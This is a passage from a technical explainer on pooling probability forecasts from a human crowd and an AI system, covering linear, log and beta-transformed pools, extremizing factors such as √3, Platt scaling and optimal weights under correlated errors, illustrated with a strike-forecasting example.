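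The general argument needs only variances and covariances. Let Y be the outcome, and let the forecasts vary from question to question. If a source is calibrated, the average outcome among all questions with a given forecast equals that forecast. So the covariance between outcome and forecast doesn't change if the forecast takes the place of the outcome, and Cov(Y, p₁) = Var(p₁). The same holds for p₂. The covariance of the pool with the outcome is then

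Cov(Y, p) = w·Var(p₁) + (1 − w)·Var(p₂)

The pool's own variance is smaller than this, because averaging two different quantities cancels part of their movement:

Var(p) = w·Var(p₁) + (1 − w)·Var(p₂) − w(1 − w)·Var(p₁ − p₂)

Subtracting one from the other leaves

Cov(Y, p) − Var(p) = w(1 − w)·Var(p₁ − p₂)

For a calibrated forecast this difference is zero. For the pooled forecast it is positive unless p₁ and p₂ always differ by the same amount. Calibrated sources have the same average forecast, the base rate, so this happens only when their forecasts are identical. A positive difference means that a straight line fitted to the outcomes as a function of the pooled forecast has a slope above 1. Outcome frequencies therefore tend to change more than the pooled forecasts do, which means the pool is underconfident.

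In the example, the crowd's forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and the AI system's have a variance of zero. With equal weights, the pool's variance is 0.01 and its covariance with the outcome is 0.02. Regressing the outcome on the pool therefore gives a slope of 2, and doubling the pool's distance from the 60% base rate turns 70% into 80% and 50% into 40%.

The argument extends to real sources, which are rarely calibrated exactly. If both sources are overconfident, each has a covariance smaller than its variance. The pool's covariance minus its variance is then the weighted average of those two negative differences, plus the same positive term. Averaging therefore always shifts the result towards underconfidence, and the average of two overconfident sources can be about right. This may partly explain why averages of many model runs tend to be too cautious when single runs are not. The importer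 should measure the pool's calibration directly, since it can't be inferred from the calibration of the sources.

Switching to the log pool doesn't solve the problem. In the union example it gives 71% after a vote to strike and 50% otherwise, nearly the same as the linear pool.

### The beta-transformed pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to compute the linear pool and then bend it. They pass the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a family of curves that rise from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, α and β:

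p = H(w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂; α, β)

If both parameters are 1, the curve is a straight line and leaves every forecast unchanged. If both are 2, the curve is 3x² − 2x³, which turns 70% into 78%, turns 30% into 22% and leaves 50% alone. Parameters below 1 would pull forecasts towards the middle. If the parameters are unequal, the forecast that stays unchanged is no longer 50%, which is useful if the base rate is far from 50%. The importer would choose the values of w, α and β that together make its past outcomes as likely as possible.

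This is close to applying Platt scaling to the pool. The two corrections are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range but differ near 0 and 1. With both parameters at 2, the beta curve turns 70% into 78% and the 2.55% for the port closure into 0.19%. A Platt correction that matches it at 70% would turn the 2.55% into 0.39%. Records with few rare events can't show which is better, so the importer should be wary of applying either curve far outside the range of its past forecasts.

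The same problem occurs when each forecast is a whole distribution, such as one over the number of days a strike will last. The average of two such distributions is often too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the beta transformation to this case and tests it on forecasts of daily maximum temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport and of stock-market returns.

### The log pool and shared evidence

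The main theoretical argument for the log pool is that it is externally Bayesian, meaning that updating every source on the same new evidence and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating.

Suppose the employer cancels a meeting with the union, and everyone agrees that this is three times as likely if a strike is coming as if one isn't. The crowd's odds go from 4 to 12 and the AI system's from 1.5 to 4.5. The log pool of the new odds is the square root of 12 × 4.5, or 7.35 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If the importer pools first, it gets 2.45 to 1, and multiplying by 3 again gives 7.35 to 1. The two orders always give the same result, because shared evidence adds the same amount to each source's log-odds and therefore to their average.

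With the linear pool, the result depends on whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling. Updating first gives 92% and 82%, which average 87.1%, while pooling first gives 87.5%. The gap is small here, but it can be large for rare events. The forecasts for the port closure were 0.1% and 5%. If new evidence is 100 times as likely if the closure is coming as if it isn't, updating first raises the forecasts to 9% and 84%, which average 47%, while pooling first gives 72%. The log pool gives 42% in either order.

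*Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) identifies all the rules that have this property. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest) shows that, under certain regularity conditions, the log pool with weights that add up to 1 is the only such rule. If an analyst fits weights that add up to 1.5, evidence that should triple the odds multiplies the pooled odds by 5.2. Any log pool that also pushes its result away from 50% therefore loses the property that is supposed to justify it.

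### The veto

The log pool's main practical weakness is that one source can override all the others. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so if one source gives 0%, the pool is 0% however small that source's weight. If one source gives 0% and another 100%, the pool is undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the convention that the pool is 0% or 100% if only one of those extremes appears and 50% if both do.

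A language model that rounds a small probability down to 0% can trigger the veto by accident. Setting a floor for every forecast before pooling prevents this, but the log pool then depends heavily on the floor chosen. Suppose the AI system gives 60% and the other source gives 0%. The log pool is 3.7% with a floor of 0.1% and 11% with a floor of 1%. The linear pool is about 30% in both cases.

The veto is right if, for example, a source gives 0% because the union signed an agreement this morning. The importer should then ignore the 60%, and a linear pool of 30% would be badly wrong. The log pool therefore works well when a source reserves extreme forecasts for events that are practically settled. If its extreme forecasts sometimes come from mistakes, such as misreading the question, the linear pool reduces the resulting error.

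### The argument over axioms

Theorists usually choose between pooling rules by listing the properties a good rule should have and looking for a rule that has them all. When Genest and Zidek surveyed this literature in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), it was already clear that no such rule would be found. Genest had shown that the only rules satisfying two appealing axioms together are those that ignore all but one of the opinions.

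The two axioms, respect for marginals and external Bayesianity, conflict when there are three or more outcomes. Respecting marginals then requires a linear pool, and a linear pool gives the same result whether updating happens before or after pooling only if all the weight is on one source. Anyone who combines two sources therefore has to give up one of the two properties.

The argument for keeping marginals is that the combined probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities the sources give that event. In an example from *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), members' views on global temperatures shouldn't affect their group's probability that a coin lands heads. The argument is convincing for unrelated events like these, but less so for a full strike and a one-day walkout. If the AI system puts most of its probability on a walkout and the crowd puts most on a full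 strike, they probably have different evidence about the union's plans, and the importer can logically take that into account.

The argument for external Bayesianity is that pooling opinions before or after updating them shouldn't change the conclusion. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company whose board is liable for an injury if its collective probability of the harm was above some threshold. Under a pooling rule without this property, the board could be liable if a court pools the board members' opinions before updating them, but not if the court updates them first.

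Defenders of the linear pool can reply that the order of pooling and updating matters only because the weights stay fixed. They can instead give more weight to the source that gave the new evidence a higher probability. Suppose the evidence for the port closure is certain to appear if the closure is coming and has a 1% chance of appearing otherwise. The source at 5% then gave that evidence a probability of about 6%, and the source at 0.1% gave it about 1.1%. If the importer multiplies each weight by these probabilities and rescales, the weights change from 50/50 to 84/16. The linear pool of the updated forecasts is then 72%, the same as pooling first. But the weights keep changing, and the importer must know the probability each source gave the evidence, which forecasting platforms don't record.

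*Combining Evidence* (2022) adds another argument for the linear pool. If every source finds that the data favor some outcome, the linear pool preserves that consensus, while other rules can lose it.

Neither axiom helps if the sources hold separate information. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right rule depends on whether the sources' probabilities rest on shared or private information. Averaging log-odds makes sense if everyone has judged the same evidence differently. If each source has evidence that the others lack, the importer should add the evidence instead of averaging it. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. It seems that the doctor should now be more than 97% confident, but both pools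 give a number between 96% and 97%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider a reader who consults several people one after another and updates their own forecast each time. If the reader averages probabilities, the result depends on the order. Someone who starts at 40% and averages first with 80% and then with 60% ends at 60%, but in the reverse order they end at 65%. Averaging log-odds step by step also makes the result depend on the order. Pettigrew and Weisberg favor a rule that multiplies the odds, which gives the same answer in any order but counts any evidence the sources share more than once. A reader who keeps all the original forecasts and pools them in one step avoids the order problem.

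Kárný (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, notes that choosing a pooling method has become harder because there are now so many, and proposes an optimization procedure to narrow the choice.

If the importer needs a forecast for a single yes/no question, the log pool satisfies both requirements, because it is externally Bayesian and the marginals requirement imposes no constraint. The requirements conflict when the sources forecast linked outcomes, such as the week in which a strike will start or the winner among several candidates. The linear pool is the safer choice there, because it gives a group of outcomes the same probability whether the forecasts are pooled before or after the outcomes are combined.

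### Matching the pool to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden found that each proper scoring rule has its own matching pooling rule. They derive it from the difference between a forecast's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. They call this difference the forecaster's exposure, a finance term for how much someone stands to gain or lose.

For the Brier score, a forecast of p scores (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so its exposure is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. For the log score, the exposure is ln(p) − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds. The matching pool is the forecast whose exposure equals the average of the sources' exposures. Averaging 2p − 1 is the same as averaging the probabilities, so the linear pool matches the Brier score. Averaging the log-odds gives the log pool, which matches the log score.

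For either score, the pool that matches it beats the average score from picking one of the two sources at random, and does so by the same amount whether or not the strike happens. No other forecast guarantees a larger gain. The table shows how much each pool gains over a random pick, with positive numbers meaning a better score.

| | Brier, strike | Brier, no strike | Log, strike | Log, no strike |
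|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, 70% | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.059 |
| Log pool, 71% | +0.016 | −0.004 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

On the Brier score, the log pool gains more than the linear pool if the strike happens but does slightly worse than a random pick if it doesn't. On the log score, the linear pool's smallest gain is 0.010, less than half the log pool's smallest gain.

The matching pool is also the probability that, if it were the true chance, would make the sources' forecasts least wrong on average, compared with forecasting that chance itself. For forecasts of 80% and 60%, it is 70% if the importer measures error by the Brier score and 71% if it uses the log score.

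The link also makes the weights easier to learn. The matching pool's score is concave in the weights, so it has a single peak that a simple step-by-step method can approach as questions resolve. For scores with a limited range, such as the Brier score, Neyman and Roughgarden show that the total shortfall against the best fixed weights grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves the bound on the average shortfall per question.

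The Brier score guarantee for averaging probabilities covers only the worst case compared with picking a source at random, and it ignores what the sources know. It therefore doesn't show that everyone who uses Brier scores should average probabilities. Which rule scores better on average depends on whether the truth tends to be closer to the linear pool or the log pool, which can only be learned from data. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that linear pooling is far more common in practice, despite evidence that the log pool often does better.

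Part of that evidence may only reflect the log pool's more extreme forecasts. With two equally weighted sources, the log pool is always at least as far from 50% as the linear pool. If the linear pool is underconfident, a slightly more extreme rule will look better even if averaging log-odds has no other merit. A fair comparison would first correct both pools for underconfidence.

The link is still useful as a consistency check. Someone who cares about the difference between 0.01% and 1% should prefer the log score and the log pool, which both treat them as very different. For someone who treats both probabilities as "almost certainly not", the Brier score and the linear pool are good enough.

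### When one source hedges

Neither simple pool corrects a miscalibrated source. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 95% probability and the AI system hedges at 80%. The linear pool is 87.5% and the log pool is 89.7%, so the AI system's hedging lowers both by a similar amount.

The linear and log pools differ more when one source is overconfident. If the crowd gives 20% and the AI system 99%, the linear pool is 60% and the log pool is 83%. If the event doesn't happen, the linear pool has a Brier score of 0.35 and the log pool 0.69. An importer who suspects that one source is overconfident, and has no record to correct it with, should lean towards the linear pool.

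With a record of past forecasts, the importer can correct and weight the sources in a single step. It fits a log pool whose weights don't have to add up to 1:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁·ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + b₂·ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

This is logistic regression with the two log-odds as inputs, or Platt scaling with two sources instead of one.

Each coefficient can both correct a source's calibration and set its weight. Suppose that events the AI system puts at 60% happen 75% of the time, and those it puts at 40% happen 25% of the time. To correct this, the importer would multiply the AI system's log-odds by 2.71. To then give both sources equal weight, it would multiply the result by 0.5. The regression can do both with one coefficient of 1.36, which is 0.5 times 2.71. With a coefficient of 0.5 for the crowd and a constant of zero, the regression combines the crowd's 80% and the AI system's 60% into 78%,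 the same as correcting the 60% to 75% and then averaging the log-odds.

The linear pool can't do this. With weights that add up to 1, it always stays between 60% and 80%. Letting the weights add up to more than 1 doesn't help, because multiplying a probability moves it away from 0% rather than 50%. A coefficient of 1.25 corrects the AI system's 60% to 75%, but it also turns its 40% into 50%, which should be 25%. Adding a constant can correct both forecasts, since 2.5 times the probability minus 0.75 gives 75% and 25%, but the same formula turns 80% into 125% and 20% into −25%.

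The double role of the coefficients makes them hard to interpret. A calibrated AI system that was much better than the crowd could get the same coefficient as a hedging one that was about as good as the crowd. So coefficients of 0.5 for the crowd and 1.36 for the AI system don't mean that the AI system deserves nearly three times as much trust. This doesn't matter for combining forecasts, but it does if the importer wants to know which source to keep, or replaces the AI system with a new version that hedges less. The old coefficient would then push the new version's forecasts too far.

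The regression also estimates three numbers, and the crowd's and the AI system's forecasts often move together, which makes their effects hard to separate. It therefore needs more resolved questions than correcting a single source does, and each question must have a forecast from both.

The extra flexibility doesn't always improve forecasts either. Peng and colleagues fitted both kinds of pool to pairs of language models, without human forecasts, and the linear pool did better. Both pools give each model a non-negative coefficient and have no constant. The linear pool applies the coefficients to the probabilities and caps the sum at 100%, while the log-odds pool applies them to the log-odds. A linear pool whose coefficients add up to less than 1 lowers every forecast, so it can correct models that overrate the chance of Yes. A log-odds pool without a constant can't shift all its forecasts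 in one direction, which may explain why it did worse. This gives an importer who uses the regression a reason to keep the constant.

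## Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

Extremizing a pooled forecast means moving it closer to 0 or 1 than the average of its sources. This makes sense if the sources have different evidence. A regression on past questions can estimate how far from 50% the pooled forecast should be. Without data on past questions, whoever combines the forecasts has to judge this from what they know about the sources.

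Suppose half of all disputes of a certain kind end in a strike. The crowd has heard that the employer broke off talks, and the AI system has found that the union is booking halls for strike meetings. Each fact alone justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The odds started at 1 to 1, so each fact multiplies them by 2.33. Someone who knew both facts would multiply twice and get odds of 5.44 to 1, or 84.5%, but any average of the two forecasts is 70%. If both sources had heard only about the talks, there would be only one fact to count, and the right forecast would be 70%.

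The multiplication is valid only if the two facts are independent once you know whether a strike is coming. If the union booked the halls because the talks broke off, the booking adds little to the evidence from the talks.

### The base rate as the starting point

The answer also depends on the base rate. The table shows what two calibrated forecasts of 70% imply when they come from separate evidence.

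| Base rate | Each source multiplies the odds by | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 98% |
| 20% | 9.3 | 96% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 84.5% |
| 70% | 1 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 38% |

If 90% of similar disputes end in a strike, a forecast of 70% reflects evidence against one. If two sources each forecast 70% based on separate evidence, the combined forecast should be 38%. A rule that always pushes the average away from 50% would instead raise it above 70%, which is the wrong direction.

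In log-odds, the general rule is

combined = base rate + d × (average of the sources − base rate)

If the sources have entirely separate evidence, the factor d is the number of sources, because each source's distance from the base rate counts in full. If they have the same evidence, d is 1 and the result is the log pool. The importer's two sources probably share some evidence, which suggests a factor between 1 and 2. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also recommends defining extremizing as a move away from the base rate, rather than from one half, as the literature usually does.

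### Noise and missing evidence

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) gives two explanations for why averages are too cautious. One is that noise near the ends of the probability scale pulls the mean toward the middle. Suppose three people have evidence that justifies 95%. One gets it right, one overreacts and says 98.8%, and one underreacts and says 80.9%. The two errors are the same size in log-odds, but the overreaction can add at most 5 points of probability because the scale stops at 100%, while the underreaction takes off 14. The mean is 91.6%, but the median and the log pool are both 95%.

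The other explanation is missing evidence. Sensible forecasters know they have seen only part of the evidence, so they stay closer to the base rate than they would with all of it. This affects the mean, the median and the average log-odds alike, because every individual forecast is too cautious as a summary of what the group knows. So if the median still needs extremizing, missing evidence is the likely cause, and the additional extremizing the mean needs measures the effect of noise.

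The difference matters for an AI system that averages ten runs of one model. The runs share the same training and mostly find the same articles, so much of their disagreement is noise. The system's developers can reduce the effect of that noise by taking the median or averaging the log-odds. The crowd also has evidence that the AI system lacks, but that is a separate problem that arises only when the importer combines the two forecasts.

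### A model with one parameter

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, turn the idea of cautious forecasters into a formula. Each forecaster's log-odds are the log-odds that the group's full evidence would justify, divided by a number a, plus a random error:

forecaster's log-odds = full log-odds / a + error

Averaging the log odds of many forecasters removes most of the random error, and multiplying the average by a corrects for forecasts that are too close to 0.5. If a is 1, the result is the ordinary log pool. On 69 geopolitical events forecast by more than 1,300 experts, this method did better than several widely used ones. It estimates only one number, so the risk of overfitting is also low.

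*Extremizing with the logistic model* describes a similar model in which 1/a is the fraction of the evidence that each forecaster picks up, so a factor of 1.73 is right if each picks up about 58% of it. The same value of a could also come from forecasters who have all the evidence but hedge, so we can't infer from a alone why forecasters are cautious.

### Modelling the overlap

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) shows why you can't tell from the forecasts alone how far to extremize. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of it land heads, so each reports a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips.

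Their model treats the evidence about an event as a large number of small pieces, some for it and some against. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees a subset, and two subsets can overlap. The best combination multiplies the average of the forecasts by a factor, on a scale called the probit, which is similar to log-odds. For two equally informed sources that each hold a share δ of all the evidence, and have a fraction λ of that in common, the factor is

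γ × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = 2/(1 + λ)

Suppose the crowd and the AI system each have 30% of the evidence about the strike, and the base rate is 50%, as the model assumes.

| Evidence in common | Factor | 80% and 60% become |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 1 | 71% |
| 80% | 1.14 | 73% |
| 50% | 1.44 | 78% |
| None | 2.65 | 93% |

The last factor is above 2 because the total evidence in this model is limited. Two sources that each have a separate 30% of the evidence leave only 40% unknown, so the outcome is much less uncertain than it is with either source alone.

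Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also prove that if forecasters are not all equally well informed, the average probit is more likely than not to need extremizing. This holds across many questions, but on a single question the average may already be too extreme, and the right extremizing factor could have any value.

The tests used data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. On 123 events forecast by 44 superforecasters, the 2016 model had a better Brier score than the log pool, the average probit and the average of the probabilities, which had the worst score.

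In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues tested a more flexible version that estimates how much each forecaster knows and how much of that knowledge each pair has in common. They compared it with the log pool of the same forecasts, using the square root of the Brier score.

| Days before expected resolution | Events | Error compared with the log pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90–120 | 49 | 2% lower |
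| 60–90 | 56 | 17% lower |
| 30–60 | 60 | 21% lower |

A 21% lower error on this scale is roughly a 38% lower Brier score. Months before the outcome, the forecasters probably had little useful evidence to combine, so most of their disagreement was noise, which averaging reduces.

These gains are over plain averages and medians. The comparison didn't include an average multiplied by a fixed factor, and the model also gives better-informed people more weight, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from extremizing. They do support the idea that forecasters hold different evidence.

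In the model, superforecasters held an estimated 80% of the available evidence on average, compared with 50% for ordinary team members and 47% for people working alone. The average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, according to the 2016 paper, because its members know a lot and share what they know. If the importer's crowd discusses the dispute in public and the AI system reads the discussion, the crowd and the AI may be more like such a team than like two people working alone.

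### The square root of 3

Overlap is hard to estimate from two forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, instead look for the fixed factor that does best when the overlap is as unfavourable as possible. Their rule is

estimate = prior + d × (average of the estimates − prior)

The person combining the forecasts must know the prior, which is the expected value before anyone has seen evidence. Each forecaster must report the expected value given what they know. The forecasters' evidence must also satisfy a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that each new piece of evidence is worth less the more you already have. Formally, giving the same extra fact to two groups must never make it harder for one group to predict the other's estimate.

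The condition fails when facts are useful only together. Suppose a union strikes if exactly one of its two branches votes for it, and each branch is equally likely to vote either way. The crowd knows how one branch voted, and the AI system knows how the other voted. Both forecast 50%, although their combined information determines the outcome. No rule that uses only the forecasts can recover that outcome.

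The best factor depends on the number of forecasters:

| Forecasters | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.72 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

The factor is a compromise, because the right value depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In one of the paper's examples, the right factor for two forecasters is 1 if they have the same evidence and 2 if their evidence is independent. The fixed factor with the best worst-case performance is 4/3, which captures 89% of the possible improvement in either case. The theorem's factor of 1.29 is slightly lower because it has to cover every arrangement of evidence that meets the condition.

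In the theorem, a rule's score is how much it reduces the squared error compared with forecasting the prior, as a share of the reduction achieved by someone who has seen all the evidence. With two forecasters, picking one at random guarantees a score of 50%, the average guarantees 71% and the extremized average guarantees 76%. No other rule can guarantee more than 76% to someone who knows the prior. With seven forecasters, the guarantees for the same three rules are 14%, 25% and 31%.

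The theorem covers averages of estimates, such as forecasts of GDP growth, but not log-odds. It also applies to a yes/no event if the outcome is coded as 1 or 0, but then the rule moves the average probability. With a prior of 50%, the importer's 70% becomes 76%. The rule can also produce probabilities above 100%. An average of 95% becomes 108%, which the importer would have to cap at 100%. Neyman and Roughgarden mention methods for extremizing probability forecasts in a footnote and add that this "is not our setting".

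People who apply √3 to log-odds are therefore using a number derived for a different problem. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, does this openly and calls it "taking a license". Neyman read a draft and objected that it wasn't clear what a prior means for log-odds, and he argued that the factor should ultimately come from data.

Sevilla did test the idea, on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. All the methods in the table give more weight to recent forecasts.

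| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Log pool | 0.116 |
| Log pool, moved away from 50% by the theorem's factor | 0.111 |
| Log pool, moved away from 50% by a factor of 1.55, the best in hindsight | 0.111 |
| Log pool, moved away from 36% by the theorem's factor | 0.106 |

The 36% is the share of these questions that resolved Yes. Extremizing from 36% instead of 50% improved the score by as much as extremizing from 50% had. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because nobody knew the share when the forecasts were made, though Sevilla found that it had been fairly stable over time.

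The result is good evidence that the factor can work for log-odds when many people's forecasts are combined. It is weaker evidence about the importer's case, because the theorem's factor is close to √3 for a platform question with dozens of forecasters but 1.29 for two sources.

### Extremizing is Platt scaling

Extremizing the log pool and applying Platt scaling to it are the same operation. If ℓ is the log pool's log-odds, extremizing by a factor d from 50% gives

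dℓ

or, in odds, the geometric mean of the sources' odds raised to the power d. Platt scaling gives slope × ℓ + constant, which is identical when the slope is d and the constant is zero. Moving away from a base rate with log-odds ℓ₀ gives

ℓ₀ + d(ℓ − ℓ₀) = dℓ − (d − 1)ℓ₀

which is Platt scaling with a slope of d and a constant of −(d − 1)ℓ₀. The constant therefore carries the base rate. With a factor of √3, it is 0.45 for a base rate of 35%.

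Alur and colleagues derive a link between Platt scaling and extremizing that they say nobody had documented before. Satopää and colleagues had come close to it in 2014 with a model whose single parameter multiplies the average log-odds.

Multiplying the average log odds of two sources by √3 is the same as using a log pool with a weight of 0.87 on each. The weights in the previous section's regression can also add up to more than 1, so that regression already extremizes as much as the past questions justify. An importer who applies √3 to the regression's output would extremize twice.

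### Applying the factor to the strike

Multiplying the log pool's log-odds of 0.90 by √3 gives 1.55, or a probability of 82.5%. At that probability, rerouting the cargo saves $12,500 on average, compared with about $1,000 at the log pool's 71%. With a base rate of 35% instead of 50%, √3 gives 88%. The factor for two sources, 1.29, gives 76% with a base rate of 50% and 79% with a base rate of 35%.

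If the crowd and the AI system have read the same articles and disagree only because they weigh them differently, the log pool's 71% is about right and 82.5% is too confident. If their evidence were entirely separate and the base rate 50%, the right answer would be 86%. The table shows how much each factor adds to the expected Brier score in these two cases.

| Factor | Forecast | Same evidence | Separate evidence |
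|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0 | 0.022 |
| 1.29 | 76% | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| √3 | 82.5% | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.022 | 0 |

The factor of 1.29 does little harm in either case. The importer should use √3 only if it has reason to think that most of the evidence is separate, which is unlikely when both sources follow the same news. The importer can measure how much human and AI errors overlap.

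If the sources share the news but each also has some evidence of its own, the importer can change the starting point instead of the factor. Suppose anyone who had read only the published reports would say 65%. The crowd's own evidence then raised its forecast to 80%, and the AI system's own evidence lowered its forecast to 60%. If the two sets of evidence are separate, the combined odds are 4 × 1.5 / 1.86, or 3.2 to 1, which is 76%. Starting from 65% avoids counting the reports twice. It also fixes the problem in the previous section, where extremizing gave shared news too much weight. News that everyone has seen raises both sources and the starting point by the same amount, so the result rises by that amount.

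The 65% is hard to estimate. Readers of Sevilla's article suggested using an earlier forecast on the same question, or asking a group of well-calibrated people who have done little research. The importer could also ask a language model for a forecast based only on the main published reports.

### Correcting the same forecast twice

The AIA system applies its slope of 1.73 before it publishes a forecast. If the AI system in the strike example worked this way, its original 60% would reach the importer as 67%. Pooling that with the crowd's 80% gives 74%, and applying a slope of √3 to the pool gives 86%. The two adjustments together multiply the AI system's original log-odds by 3 but the crowd's by only 1.73, even though the importer hasn't decided to trust the AI system more.

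If someone had extremized the crowd's forecast too, it would arrive as 92%, and the final result would be 94%. The same two original forecasts gave 82.5% after a single correction, so the implied chance of no strike would fall from 17.5% to 6%.

Even if a system already extremizes its forecasts, it may be right to extremize the pool further, because the system can have evidence that the crowd lacks. The system's own correction deals with hedging and with noise between its runs, but it can't account for the crowd's evidence, which the system didn't have. The importer should therefore estimate any further extremizing factor from the system's published forecasts, not from its forecasts before that correction.

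### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

Even when the evidence is separate, the right forecast can be closer to the base rate than the average is. Suppose 20% of disputes end in a strike, and the two forecasts are 5% and 60%. Their average is 32.5%. Combining their evidence gives odds of 0.32 to 1, or a probability of 24%, which is closer to 20% because the two sources' evidence points in opposite directions and most of it cancels out.

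The method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* moves the average either away from the base rate or closer to it. On several public data sets, it moved the average closer in 18% to 73% of cases, and much more often when the forecasts were on both sides of the base rate. Extremizing every average by a fixed factor will therefore push many of them the wrong way, even if the factor improves the overall score.

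A fixed factor also doesn't change with how much the forecasts differ. In a comment on Sevilla's article, Neyman suspected that extremizing makes less sense the less forecasts vary, because agreement suggests that the forecasters know the same things. If the crowd and the AI system both said 70%, they could have reached that number from separate evidence or from the same article. The second is more likely when forecasters follow the same news.

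Recent results for AI forecasts are mixed. The slope that helped the AIA system in 2025 hurt GPT-5.1 in 2026. The panels of language-model agents that Li, Tao and colleagues tested needed slopes below 1 even though their forecasts were pooled, so pooled forecasts aren't always too cautious. These tests cover only AI forecasts, and a pool of people and AI could behave differently.

The case for extremizing is also weaker when the human forecast is a market price. Traders see the price before they bet, and those with evidence it doesn't yet reflect can profit by moving it. The price may therefore already combine evidence that a median of independent forecasts would not.

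The importer can check a proposed factor against past questions. A factor of √3, which moves 71% to 82.5%, improves the Brier score only if events pooled at 71% happen more than 77% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A factor of 1.29 moves 71% only to 76%, so the threshold is about 73.5%. With 100 resolved questions pooled near 71%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 4 points. This sample is enough to rule out √3 if the pool is calibrated and the observed frequency is near 71%, but not enough to choose between 1.29 and no extremizing.

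## Shared information and shared mistakes

The importer already has the crowd's forecast, so the AI system's forecast helps only if its errors differ from the crowd's. If both forecasts are 20 points too high, any average of them is also 20 points too high, but if one is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel. How often that happens determines how much weight the AI system's forecast should get.

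### The best weight on the AI system

The error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). In this section w is the weight on the AI system, so the linear pool's error is 1 − w times the crowd's error plus w times the AI system's. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives the pool's Brier score:

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the crowd's and the AI system's errors, which are the square roots of their Brier scores. The error correlation ρ measures how far the two miss in the same direction on the same questions. The formula assumes that neither source is too high or too low on average. The weight that makes the score as low as possible is

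w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Bates and Granger published this result in 1969. The weight reaches zero when ρ equals σ₁/σ₂, the crowd's error divided by the AI system's.

Suppose the crowd's typical error is 0.30 and the AI system's is 0.36, which correspond to Brier scores of 0.090 and 0.130. The threshold is then 0.30/0.36, or 0.83.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the AI system | Brier score at that weight | Brier score with equal weights |
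|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 34% | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 0.65 | 25% | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| 0.83 | 0% | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | −29% | 0.088 | 0.104 |

The crowd alone scores 0.090, so an equal-weight average beats it only if the correlation is below 0.65. Something similar may have happened in the tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), where people and models predicted the success of new ventures. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and combining them with the best human's predictions lowered that figure to 0.67.

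Above the threshold, the best weight on the AI system's forecast is negative. At a correlation of 0.90, the importer should move the crowd's 80% away from the AI system's 60%, to 86%. Both sources make the same mistake and the AI system makes more of it, so the gap between them shows which way the crowd is wrong. Few records are good enough to justify using a negative weight. With 100 resolved questions, a measured correlation of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best weight could be anything from 18% to −13%, and it is safer to treat negative weights as zero.

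The formula also shows why Xu and colleagues warn that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger, redundant one. When an AI system has a typical error of 0.32 and its errors have a correlation of 0.85 with the crowd's, the best pool scores 0.088. A system with a larger typical error of 0.36 but a correlation of only 0.65 gives a better score of 0.085.

### Why errors correlate even when the evidence is separate

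On yes/no questions, two forecasters' errors are correlated even if they share no evidence. For example, when a strike surprises everyone, every forecast was too low, even though no forecaster copied another.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for calibrated sources. If a source has a Brier score of B and the base rate is q, its forecasts are on average B/q too low when the event happens and B/(1 − q) too high when it doesn't. With entirely separate evidence, the two sources' errors have nothing else in common, and the correlation works out as

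ρ = σ₁σ₂ / (q(1 − q))

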